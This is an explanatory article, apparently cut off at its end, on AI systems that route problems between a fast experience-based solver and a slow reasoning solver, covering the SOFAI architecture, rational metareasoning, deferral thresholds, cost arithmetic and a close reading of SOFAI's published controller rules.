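# Systems that route problems between fast and slow solvers

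## What is a system that routes between fast and slow solvers?

A system that routes between fast and slow solvers is an AI system with two ways of solving the same kind of problem and a third part that picks between them. One solver is fast and draws on past experience. The other searches or reasons step by step, which takes more time or money. Researchers have built such systems for path-finding and automated planning and, more recently, from language models. They hope to get close to the slow solver's quality without running it on every problem.

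*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. An agent has to cross a nine-by-nine grid, one move at a time, in any of eight directions. It loses 4 points for every move and another 50 for entering certain cells or colours, or for moving in certain directions. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal. One move in ten fails and lands the agent on a random neighbouring cell.

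In each cell the agent first looks up the moves it has made from there and the rewards that followed, and proposes the move with the best record. In a familiar cell it usually makes that move, unless the trip is going badly or the record gives little confidence. In a cell it has seldom visited, a second component checks whether the expected gain from deliberating justifies the time. If it does, a slower procedure compares all the available moves by how directly each one leads to the goal and how well it avoids the penalties. The agent then adds the chosen move to its record. The slow procedure chose most of the moves at first, but after about 450 trips the agent was relying on its record more often.

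The part that proposes a move from the record is a *fast solver*, which answers from past experience with little computation and no search or extended reasoning. The part that compares the moves is a *slow solver*, which searches, plans or reasons in many steps and uses more computation. The *controller* decides which solver's answer the system uses. Ganapini and colleagues call these three System 1, System 2 and the metacognitive agent, and the whole design SOFAI, for Slow and Fast AI.

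A fast solver's past experience can take many forms. In the grid, it is a table of old trips. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a later and fuller account from the same group, also counts a language model as a fast solver, because it answers from what it learned in training. Symbolic planners and search algorithms count as slow solvers. A fast solver is fast only after it has learned, and timing a single answer leaves out its training time.

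Fast and slow are relative terms. The same 2025 paper counts chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a slow method, so one network can be fast or slow depending on how it is run. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses SOFAI with an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

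A slow solver also isn't always better than a fast one. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, the SOFAI group's article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example from a test domain called Briefcaseworld. With 60 seconds per problem, a planner called FastDownward, set up to look for optimal plans, solved only 6 of 100 problems because it ran out of time. A language model fine-tuned on planning problems solved 23.

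### Where the controller sits

Designers can place the controller at different points, and the placement determines how much information it has when it decides.

In a *cascade*, the fast solver always answers first, and the controller then decides whether to call the slow one. SOFAI works this way. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), the short paper that set out the architecture, gives two reasons for this order. The system can act at once when it doesn't need the slow solver, and the controller can inspect the fast solver's proposed answer and its confidence in that answer before using more resources. The drawback is that every problem passed to the slow solver has already used the resources of a fast attempt.

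In *up-front routing*, the controller picks a solver before any has run. This avoids wasting a fast attempt on problems that need the slow solver, but the controller has to estimate a problem's difficulty from its surface features, without an answer to check.

The remaining layout runs both solvers in parallel. The system can use the fast answer until the slow one arrives, or blend the two. This saves waiting time but not computation, because the slow solver runs on every problem. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, match these designs to competing models of human reasoning. Some psychologists hold that intuition answers first and deliberation may follow, which resembles a cascade. Others hold that both run from the start and monitor each other. Gronchi and Perini also describe a hybrid model,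 in which a shallow monitor always runs and starts a deeper process only when it detects a conflict. They found no AI system with this design. SOFAI's controller comes fairly close, since it runs a quick check on every fast answer and a more careful one only if the first check fails.

A designer also has to choose whether the controller decides once per problem or at every step. The 2021 paper describes an instance of each. In the grid, the solvers can only choose the next move, so the controller acts at every cell and a single trip may mix moves from both solvers. In epistemic planning, which means planning around what several agents know and believe, the solvers produce a whole plan at a time and the controller decides once. Deciding once gives the controller fewer chances to change course, but it suits solvers that know their domain well enough to manage a whole sequence themselves.

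### Where the idea comes from

The split between quick reaction and slow planning is much older than SOFAI. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace it through the agent designs of the 1980s and 1990s. In a 1995 survey, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described the approach they considered classical, a deliberative agent that reasons over a symbolic model of its world. They saw two difficulties: translating the real world into symbols accurately and promptly, and getting an agent to represent and reason about real processes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already taken the opposite approach in 1986 with reactive agents, which had no internal model, only rules that tied a condition to an action. Purely reactive agents respond immediately but can cope only with situations their designer anticipated. Hybrid designs combine a reactive part and a planning part in one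 agent.

SOFAI's fast solver resembles a reactive agent in its speed. But a designer writes a reactive agent's rules beforehand, while the fast solver in the grid builds up its own, partly from moves that the slow solver worked out, so it can handle more situations as it is used.

A second line of work comes from computer science, where John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem in 1976. Given a problem *x* with measurable features *f(x)*, a set of algorithms, and a measure *p(a, x)* of how well algorithm *a* performs on *x*, the task is to find a rule *S* from features to algorithms that maximizes *p(S(f(x)), x)*. This is the general form of up-front routing, and the algorithms need not differ in speed.

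The names come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularised the terms System 1, for quick and intuitive judgement, and System 2, for effortful reasoning. Kahneman also described how tasks can move from System 2 to System 1. A child reads slowly and with effort but years later reads without trying, though for most people long arithmetic always takes effort.

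Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) turned this into a research programme in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. They drew what they called a very loose parallel between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and logic, search and planning. The paper reports no experiments and consists mostly of ten groups of open questions. The fifth group, on when a system should switch between the two and what should trigger the switch, bears most directly on routing. They suggested triggers such as System 1 failing to find a solution, a high-stakes decision, or a decision that somebody will have to explain to a third party. Drawing on Brooks and on Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, they proposed an overall structure of many simple components that a governing scheme calls on when needed. The 2021 paper gave that governing role to a single controller,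 using the psychologists' term *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

### How it differs from a portfolio of algorithms

An algorithm portfolio is a set of methods for the same problem plus a selector that picks the one likely to do best on a given instance. This closely resembles a system with a fast solver, a slow solver and a controller. The 2021 SOFAI paper claims that SOFAI is different, but justifies this in a single sentence, citing the nature of the two solvers and the way the controller manages them. Later SOFAI papers explain the difference more fully.

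One difference from an ordinary portfolio is that the fast solver is the default. It starts automatically on each new problem, while the slow solver runs only if the controller calls it.

The other difference is that the solvers learn from each other. The grid experiment offers some evidence of this. The fast solver performed badly throughout when it ran alone, because it had only its own poor moves to learn from. Inside SOFAI, the same solver improved steadily, and Ganapini and colleagues attribute this to the good moves that the slow solver had left in the shared record. A portfolio whose members never learn from one another can't produce this effect. The improvement also complicates measurement, because the fast solver is better on the thousandth trip than on the first.

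The second difference doesn't hold for every SOFAI system. In the planning version, the controller only makes decisions as problems arrive and does not update the language model that serves as the fast solver. Without learning, the system has only a fixed order of solvers and a program that checks the proposed plan, so it could fairly be called a two-solver portfolio with a good test in between.

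### Does the mind have two systems?

Booch and colleagues wrote that ample evidence supports the theories they drew on, but many psychologists would object. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) attacked the idea that mental processes come in two types, one intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful, and the other with none of these properties. In a follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they argued that psychologists should drop the typology because nobody has shown that the four properties go together, there are good reasons to think they don't, and the properties are themselves incoherent. Typing, for example, can be intentional without being effortful, since a practised typist means to type each word but spends almost no effort on finding the keys.

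Five dual-process theorists, among them Gordon Pennycook and Wim De Neys, replied to the original article that their theories need only one defining difference between the two types, and that other differences need not accompany it. Melnikoff and Bargh gave an effective answer. They argued that a theory predicts nothing if it defines the types by one property and links that property to no others, and they quoted papers in which the defenders themselves kept describing one type as fast, effortless and automatic all at once. Sherman and Klein (2023) take a middle position in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, valuing the approach as a rule of thumb but denying that it describes behaviour accurately.

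In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but rejects the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that some answers are available only to deliberation. His example is a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives the better odds, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the standard account, people count the red marbles intuitively and can work out the ratio only by deliberating.

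The evidence fits that account poorly. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises experiments in which people gave only slightly fewer correct answers when they were under time pressure or holding something else in memory. When people gave a quick first answer and then had time to reconsider, most of those who ended up with the correct answer had given it at the start. The effects are also small outside logic puzzles. De Neys cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which limiting deliberation, or encouraging intuition, raised the share of cooperative choices by 3.1% on average.

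Exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the better answer, makes switching hard to explain. If the fast mode has no answer that conflicts with its first one, it can't detect the need for a second look unless deliberation has already begun. De Neys's earlier work suggests a solution: intuition produces several answers at once, and a conflict between them triggers deliberation. Gronchi and Perini see a similarity between a model of this family and a technique for language models that samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent answer.

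SOFAI's designers reply in their 2025 paper that the system simulates how the two modes interact in human decisions and is not meant to copy what happens "at the neurological and physiological level". Booch and colleagues had similarly called the two systems "metaphors and short-hands". This answers an objection about neurons, but the critics' objections concern the interaction between the two modes, which SOFAI borrows.

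Even so, the criticism applies less to a machine than to a theory of the mind. A planner and a lookup table are clearly separate, and each one's properties occur together because engineers built it that way. The criticism still applies to the switch between them, because psychology has no agreed account of it for engineers to copy. Engineers therefore have to answer the fifth question on Booch and colleagues' list by experiment.

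The group does not always keep to its own disclaimer. The *Communications of the ACM* article supports having a separate controller by citing brain-imaging research that found metacognition to be separable from other mental processes. It also gives an engineering reason that doesn't depend on psychology: with a central controller, people can add or remove solvers without each solver having to keep track of the others. The claims that SOFAI behaves like a human deserve similar caution, because Ganapini and colleagues measured human-likeness in the grid without using trips by actual people. They compared the agent's trips with those of a mathematical model of human choice, which was also the agent's slow solver.

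## When is it worth calling the slow solver?

The agent in the grid deliberated only if the expected gain justified the time. That test is an instance of *rational metareasoning*, a general principle that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in its standard form in 1991. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) explains it step by step. An agent always has a default action, which it would take if it stopped thinking now. Performing a computation might lead it to a different action. The benefit of the computation is the utility of the action the agent would take afterwards minus the utility of the default action, and its net value is that benefit minus the utility lost through the delay. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then it acts.

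So a computation has no value if it can't change the agent's choice, even if it improves the agent's estimates. Russell (1990) applied this in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* to a program for the board game Othello, which skipped any position that couldn't change which move looked best. The program won six of eight games against alpha-beta, a standard search method, looking six moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine.

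### From the principle to a rule for routing

In a cascade, the default action is to return the fast answer, and the only computation on offer is a call to the slow solver. Suppose a correct answer is worth V more than a wrong one, in the same unit as the cost of computing. If p_fast is the probability that the fast answer is correct, returning it yields V × p_fast on average. Calling the slow solver yields V × p_slow − c_slow, where p_slow is the probability that the slow solver would get this problem right and c_slow is the full cost of the call, including any delay. So the controller should defer when

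V × (p_slow − p_fast) > c_slow

If a correct answer is worth 100 units and a slow call costs 20, the slow solver has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points to be worth calling. If a correct answer is worth 1,000, a gain of more than two points is enough.

Both probabilities are for the current problem, given what the controller knows about it. If the controller used each solver's average accuracy instead, it would make the same decision every time, and the system would always return the same solver's answers. Routing helps only to the extent that the gap between the solvers' chances of being correct varies from problem to problem and the controller can detect some of that variation.

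The rule assumes that the slow answer replaces the fast one. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) uses a more general formula from Russell and Wefald, in which the agent picks whichever action looks best after computing. Under that formula, a computation can't be expected to make the choice worse, leaving aside the time and compute it uses. In a system that always overwrites the fast answer, calling the slow solver can make the result worse. In Briefcaseworld, for example, the fine-tuned language model beat the planner, so deferring every problem to the planner would have lowered the score.

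The gain needed to justify calling the slow solver depends on when the controller decides. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a cascade has already run the fast solver when the controller decides, so the gain has to cover the full cost of the slow call plus any remaining checks. An up-front router that picks the slow solver avoids the fast call, so the gain only has to cover the difference, c_slow − c_fast. If the fast call costs 1 unit and the slow call costs 20, a gain worth 19.5 units justifies choosing the slow solver at the start but not escalating to it later.

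Many slow solvers can run for varying lengths of time, and the same reasoning determines when to stop them. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) models a method whose answer has value 1 − e^(−kt) after *t* seconds, while each second of delay reduces the net value by *c*. The best stopping time is −ln(c/k)/k, when the gain from running a moment longer equals the loss from delay. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the method should run for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling *c* cuts the running time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02, so the solver is barely worth calling.

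Looking one step ahead works for a single slow solver, but it can mislead when there are several. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each search step as if it were the last before acting, and showed that this assumption fails in general. A step with no value of its own may make a later step useful. A controller that considers only the next model in a chain of three or four can therefore stop too early.

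### Rejecting, selecting and deferring

Statisticians and engineers had derived a similar rule in a different way. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognisers that may decline to classify an input. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability that the best guess is correct falls below a fixed threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with this penalty-based model.

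The deferral rule can be rearranged into the same form: keep the fast answer when p_fast ≥ p_slow − c_slow/V. If the slow solver is equally accurate on every problem, this threshold is constant. For example, if the slow solver is right 90% of the time, the call cost is 20 and a correct answer is worth 100, the controller keeps any fast answer that is at least 70% likely to be correct.

*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives this threshold for a small and a large model. It also shows that inaccurate probabilities increase the expected loss by at most the average gap between the small model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy at that confidence. An inaccurate probability only matters when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and the resulting mistake adds no more loss than the gap itself. Confidence that is off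 by five points on average therefore adds at most the equivalent of five errors per hundred problems. Some of that loss is avoidable because, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, separate thresholds for separate classes do better than Chow's single threshold when the probabilities contain errors. In a router, that would mean one threshold per type of problem.

All of this requires a value for V, and often nobody can supply one. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of pricing an autopilot's decision to hand control back to the driver. It lets the user set a tolerable error rate instead. The classifier answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. An algorithm uses labelled examples to find a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate on answered inputs (the *selective risk*) under the target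 while answering as large a share of inputs (the *coverage*) as it can. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses for at most 2% of the images it answered, and it answered almost 60% of them. Because the labelled examples fix the threshold, the scores only have to rank the inputs correctly and need not be true probabilities.

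The deferral rate of a cascade is one minus the coverage of its fast solver. Unlike a selective classifier, which leaves rejected inputs unanswered, a cascade sends them to the slow solver, which may get them wrong. *UCCI* (2026) therefore sets an accuracy target for the whole system and looks for the cheapest policy that reaches it on average.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train the first solver to account for the second solver's mistakes. In ordinary rejection learning, the model incurs a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer. In their version, *learning to defer*, the penalty is the next decision-maker's loss on that case. If that loss is the same for every case, the two training objectives coincide, so rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment.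 Low confidence would lead it to pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway.

The deferral rule includes p_slow because the slow solver does better on some problems than on others. A controller that uses only the fast solver's confidence treats the slow solver as equally good on every problem it receives.

### What a routed system costs

Let r be the deferral rate, the share of problems that the controller passes to the slow solver. A cascade runs the fast solver on everything, so its average cost per problem is

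c_fast + r × c_slow

An up-front router runs one solver per problem, plus the router itself:

c_router + (1 − r) × c_fast + r × c_slow

Always using the slow solver costs c_slow. The cascade is cheaper as long as the deferral rate r is below 1 − c_fast/c_slow. If the slow solver costs 20 times as much as the fast one, the break-even rate is 95%. If it costs only twice as much, the break-even rate is 50%, and deferring more than half the problems costs more than always using the slow solver.

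At the same deferral rate, a cascade costs r × c_fast − c_router more than up-front routing. This difference is small when the fast solver is cheap, so inspecting an actual answer before deciding whether to defer usually costs little extra. The added delay is harder to accept than the added cost, because a user with a hard problem waits for both solvers in turn.

The slow solver's cost often rises with difficulty, and the controller tries to send it the difficult problems. De Sabbata and colleagues found that every language model they tested wrote more reasoning on harder questions. In the formulas, c_slow for a cascade should therefore be the average cost of the problems it defers, which may be well above the average over all problems. If the slow solver costs 20 units on average overall but 30 on the deferred problems, a cascade that defers 38% of problems costs 12.4 units per problem instead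 of 8.6.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a fast solver is right on 70% of problems and uses 1 unit of compute per problem, while a slow solver is right on 90% and uses 20. The controller sends the slow solver 80% of the problems the fast solver gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right.

Out of 1,000 problems, the fast solver gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The controller defers 240 of the wrong answers and 140 of the right ones, or 38% of all problems, so the average cost per problem is 1 + 0.38 × 20 = 8.6. The cascade keeps 560 correct fast answers. If the slow solver is right on 90% of the 380 deferred problems, it adds 342 more, for a total of 902, or about 90%. The cascade then matches the slow solver's accuracy at 43% of its cost.

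*Random deferral*, which sends the same share of problems to the slow solver by chance, is a baseline for measuring the controller's contribution. It gets 0.62 × 70% + 0.38 × 90%, or about 78%, so a controller is useful only if it beats that figure. At the other extreme, the *perfect selector* is an imagined controller that defers exactly the problems where the slow solver would do better. Here, those are the 270 problems that the fast solver gets wrong and the slow one gets right. Deferring them gives 97% accuracy at a cost of 6.4.

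This arithmetic assumes that the slow solver is as accurate on the fast solver's failures as on other problems, which is optimistic because some problems are hard for both. If the slow solver is right on only 70% of the problems that the fast one fails, it must be right on about 98.6% of the rest to keep its overall accuracy at 90%. The 240 errors that the controller catches then yield 168 correct answers, and the 140 needless deferrals yield 138. Adding the 560 correct answers that the system keeps from the fast solver gives 866, or about 87%.

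| System | Average cost | Accuracy, unrelated errors | Accuracy, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Slow solver alone | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Random deferral of 38% | 8.6 | 78% | 78% |
| Controller, deferring 38% | 8.6 | 90% | 87% |
| Perfect selector | 6.4 (unrelated), 5.2 (overlapping) | 97% | 91% |

The controller is equally good at spotting the fast solver's errors in both cases, yet the cascade is now 3.4 points less accurate than the slow solver. But it saves 11.4 units per problem, which makes it the best choice when a correct answer is worth between about 46 and 335 units. The slow solver is better above that range, and the fast solver should work alone below it.

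### Why overlapping errors matter

A cascade gives the same answer as the slow solver on every problem it defers, so it can only beat the slow solver on the problems it keeps. In the example, it keeps 620 of the 1,000 problems, and the fast solver gets 560 of those right. If the two solvers' errors are unrelated, the slow solver would have gotten 558 right, so the cascade is about as accurate. If their errors overlap, the slow solver would have gotten 594 right and the cascade does worse, because the problems the controller keeps are mostly easy ones and the slow solver almost never fails on those.

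A perfect selector fails only when both solvers fail, so no system that returns one of their two answers can have an error rate below the share of problems that both get wrong. In the example, that share rises from 3% to 9% when the errors overlap more. If the slow solver failed only on problems that the fast one also failed, no controller could be more accurate than the slow solver, though a perfect selector could match its 90% accuracy at a cost of 5.

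*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested a real pair on 600 questions about which command to give in the video game Doom. The fast solver, Laya, is a typed-decision model, a small model that picks among given options in a single pass and returns a probability for each. It agreed with a rule-based expert on 56% of the questions, and the slow solver, a reasoning model called Qwen3.6, agreed on 69%. Sending Qwen3.6 the 30% of questions on which Laya was least confident raised the score to 75%, 15 points better than sending a random 30%. A selector that sent only Laya's mistakes would have reached 76% at the same rate, which implies that Qwen3.6 was right on roughly two thirds of those mistakes. That is close to its overall accuracy, so the two models' errors overlapped little.

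With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.6 scored 58% alone, and the gain over random deferral fell to 7 points. Like Laya, it now had a strong bias towards wrongly choosing to collect items, which accounted for 97% of its errors. This shared bias could explain the smaller gain. Qwen3.6's lower accuracy could also explain it, but the results for Gemma 4 make that less convincing. Gemma 4, with reasoning, scored 50% alone, worse than Laya, partly because it ran out of its token budget on a third of the questions. Deferring to it still raised the score to 67%, compared with 64% for the more accurate Qwen3.6 without reasoning. A slow solver that is less accurate overall can therefore help if it is right on the questions the fast one gets wrong.

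Bailo chose the best fast model and the deferral rate on the same questions that produced these scores, which biases them upward. When he chose them on half of the games and tested on the other half, the gain over random deferral was still 13 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 18. The pair also scored 5 points higher than the better solver alone, but the interval ran from −12 to 11, so that advantage was not reliable.

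Overlap between the solvers' failures can also make the controller's signal less useful. The slow solver may fail the same problems that the fast solver is unsure about, so deferring them would gain little even if the confidence score is excellent at finding the fast solver's errors. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) gives a formula for this in chains of language models. It relates the gain from escalating to AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and includes terms for the later models as well as the current one.

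### The controller's own cost

The controller also uses time and money, and it runs on every problem, including those the fast solver gets right. In the worked example, the cascade saves 11.4 units per problem compared with always using the slow solver. A controller that costs 0.5 units barely reduces that saving. If the controller is a reasoning model at half the slow solver's price, the total rises to 18.6 units and the saving falls to 1.4.

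With overlapping errors, the perfect selector is 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the example's controller and costs 3.4 units less per problem. If a correct answer is worth 100 units, the perfect selector would be worth 7.8 units more per problem than the controller, so no real improvement to the controller could justify spending more than that.

Horvitz and Breese treated this as a problem of dividing time between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. Total time also includes the time spent working out the best split. If the only goal is to finish sooner, planning should stop when another second of it shortens the solving by exactly one second. Deciding how long to deliberate is itself deliberation, which risks a regress. They limited this by solving the equations in advance, so that finding the best split took a short, constant time.

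Later work gives more reason not to calculate the best choice of solver for every problem. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that fully optimising the choice of computations for each decision is seldom useful, because it takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Select Computations*, also describe the optimal choice as computationally intractable. Both papers move the hard work to before the system runs. Russell and Subramanian have the designer find the best program for a given machine and environment, and Callaway and colleagues train an approximation to the optimal choice.

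In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) require the controller that chooses between a reactive policy and a planner to use little computation. They allow it only inputs that the system can compute without search, such as the distance to the goal and the reactive policy's uncertainty. Their tasks also make V easy to compare with the time spent planning, because the aim is to reach the goal quickly and both can be measured in time. SOFAI's two-stage check also limits the computation spent on choosing a solver.

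## How does the SOFAI architecture choose between its solvers?

SOFAI's controller follows the rule from the previous section and calls the slow solver when the expected gain outweighs the resources the call would use. It estimates both from records of the system's past. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Francesca Rossi, one of SOFAI's designers, describes the aim as a structure that could "govern which reasoning mode to use, and when". Her group has also applied this structure to planning, in *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), and to language models, in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*. The grid shows most clearly how the controller works, because the group published the controller's rules for it line by line in 2022 and again, much revised, in 2025.

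### Solvers, records and the controller's jobs

As in any cascade, the fast solver answers first, and it attaches a confidence level to its answer. Both solvers and the controller use shared records, which the 2021 paper on metacognition divides into three models. The *model of self* holds each solver's past decisions, their rewards, and the time and memory used. The *model of the world* holds the tasks, the environment and the actions available in each state. The *model of others* holds information about other agents. The agent in the grid is alone, so it has no model of others.

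The controller picks a solver for the next move in real time. It also learns by adding to a record, without retraining the fast solver. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, after each trip that reaches the goal the controller stores the move made in every cell on the route, any penalty, the cell where the agent landed, the time the choice took and the solver that made it. Finally, it reflects by replaying some recent trips with the slow solver alone to check whether it should have called that solver more often.

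### Two checks before a slow call

In the 2021 paper, the controller chooses a solver in real time using a quick check and, if needed, a careful one. In the quick check, it makes sure that enough time and memory remain for both checks, and compares the fast solver's confidence with the expected reward for the task. If the confidence is high enough for that reward, or if resources are short, the system uses the fast answer. Otherwise, in the careful check, the controller looks up how the slow solver has done on this task, estimates the resources a run would use, and calls the slow solver only if the expected extra reward outweighs them. The designers expected the quick check to settle many cases.

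The controller values the fast solver's proposal by multiplying its expected reward by the solver's confidence. The designers call this risk-averse, which is accurate for positive rewards because lower confidence reduces the value of a gain. But nearly all rewards in the grid are negative, so lower confidence makes a loss look smaller. The fast solver that Ganapini and colleagues built in 2022 ranks its moves by the same product. If it expects one move to lose 100 points with confidence 0.9 and another to lose 120 points with confidence 0.5, the products are −90 and −60, so it picks the second move, which has both the larger expected loss and the lower confidence.

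SOFAI computes its confidence in a move as sigmoid((r − 0.5)/σ), where r is how often the agent has chosen that move from that cell, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that followed, and the sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Confidence is therefore high when a move is habitual and its rewards are steady, even if the move is bad. The formula also gives values close to 0.5 when rewards vary widely. Breaking one constraint carries a 50-point penalty, so σ can easily reach 20, and then even a move that the agent makes 90% of the time gets a confidence of 0.505. The 2022 controller counts a move as low-confidence only at 0.4 or below. No move can score that low unless σ is under about 1.2 points, so this test should rarely flag a move unless the code rescales the rewards first.

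In 2022, three things triggered the careful check: low confidence, a cell from which the agent had moved 200 times or fewer, and a trip that was going worse than usual. The check divided the expected gain by the cost of the slow solver's time and called the slow solver if the result was above a threshold. Ganapini and colleagues set the threshold to zero in the experiments they reported. Any positive gain divided by a positive cost is above zero, so the cost did not affect this comparison. The controller called the slow solver whenever it expected any gain and enough time remained.

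### The 2025 rule, step by step

In 2025, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues rewrote both checks. In an invented example of the new rule, the fast solver proposes a move with confidence 0.8, and 60% of its past moves broke no constraint. The trip has 400 milliseconds left, and the slow solver usually takes 20 milliseconds to choose a move.

The controller first sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence in this move and its past record. Here that is 0.6. The record covers the whole grid, so mistakes in one corner lower the controller's trust everywhere.

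The controller then does a quick check. It accepts the fast move if the trip's total reward so far is at least 0.95 times the usual total at this cell and trust is above the *risk aversion*, a number from 0 to 1 that a person sets to show how much a mistake would matter. If trust is 0.6, the controller looks further when risk aversion is 0.7, but accepts the move when risk aversion is 0.5, as long as the reward condition is also met.

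The controller then checks the time budget by dividing the slow solver's expected time by the time remaining. Here that is 20 milliseconds over 400, or 0.05. If the ratio is above 1, the slow solver can't finish in time, and the controller keeps the fast solver's move. The same ratio later counts against calling the slow solver, and it grows as time runs out. With 25 milliseconds left, it would be 0.8.

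After that, with a small probability, ε × (1 − risk aversion), the controller skips the comparison and picks either solver at random with equal odds, which gives it fresh evidence about both. If ε were 0.1 and risk aversion were 0.7, this would happen on 3% of the moves that reach this step. At a risk aversion of 1 it never happens.

The last step is the comparison itself. The controller calls the slow solver if

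expected reward of the slow solver − expected reward of the fast move ≥ cost − reflection

Higher risk aversion increases the penalties in both expected rewards. Suppose the expected rewards, on a common scale, are 0.50 for the slow solver and 0.42 for the fast one. The gain of 0.08 exceeds the cost of 0.05, so the controller calls the slow solver. If recent reflection had counted against the slow solver, with a value of −0.1, the required gain would rise to 0.15 and the controller would keep the fast solver's move.

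The common scale matters because rewards in the grid run to tens or hundreds of points, while the cost never exceeds 1 at this stage. If the controller used raw points, time would hardly count. The printed rule has no rescaling step. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* does describe one, but it also describes a different comparison, between the record of slow-only moves from a cell and the record of all moves from that cell, whichever solver made them. That comparison depends on the cell and ignores the move that the fast solver has just proposed.

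### The tolerance test with negative rewards

The factor of 0.95 in the quick check is meant as a tolerance, but it makes the check stricter when totals are negative. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues explain that the controller should consider the slow solver only when the trip's total is clearly lower than usual. With a usual total of 100, the threshold is 95, so a trip at 97 passes. But the agent loses 4 points for every move and earns its only 10 points on arrival, so its total is negative throughout the trip. If the usual total is −100, the threshold is −95, and a trip at −97 fails even though it is doing slightly better than usual.

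The results of the *ablation*, which tested the effect of changing the factor, don't fit the printed rule either. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tried factors of 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and lower factors led to fewer slow calls. With one of the fast solvers, the slow solver chose 13% of the moves at a factor of 0.5, 25% at 0.95 and 27% at 1. When totals are negative, the printed rule should instead produce more slow calls at lower factors. If trips usually total −100, a factor of 0.5 puts the threshold at −50, and nearly every trip would fall below it.

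The 2022 rule instead divided the trip's total by the usual total, and the controller looked closer when the ratio was at or below the factor. Dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality, so the two rules are opposites in the grid, where the usual total is negative. The table shows which totals make the controller look closer when the usual total is −100. Its last column shows a rule that the group has not published.

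| Factor | 2025 rule: total < factor × usual | 2022 rule: total ÷ usual ≤ factor | Unpublished: total < usual ÷ factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below −50 | −50 or better | below −200 |
| 0.95 | below −95 | −95 or better | below −105 |
| 1 | below −100 | −100 or better | below −100 |

The 2022 rule matches the direction of the ablation, but it makes the controller check trips closely when they are going well and accept them when they are going badly. The rule in the last column fits both the ablation and the stated purpose, so the line printed in 2025 almost certainly did not produce the ablation results. The results tables call the factor *t2*, its name in 2022, which suggests that the older form survived in the code. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues released that code under an open licence, so readers can check which rule ran.

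### Reflection

In the reflection phase, the controller takes the most recent share of its stored trips and rebuilds each one using only the slow solver. It scores every trip by multiplying its reward by its length, so that with negative rewards a higher score means a shorter or cleaner trip. It then computes

reflection = sum of (actual score − rebuilt score) / sum of |actual score − rebuilt score|

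which always lies between −1 and 1. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues write that the value is positive when the slow-only trips were better, which would lower the bar for calling the slow solver.

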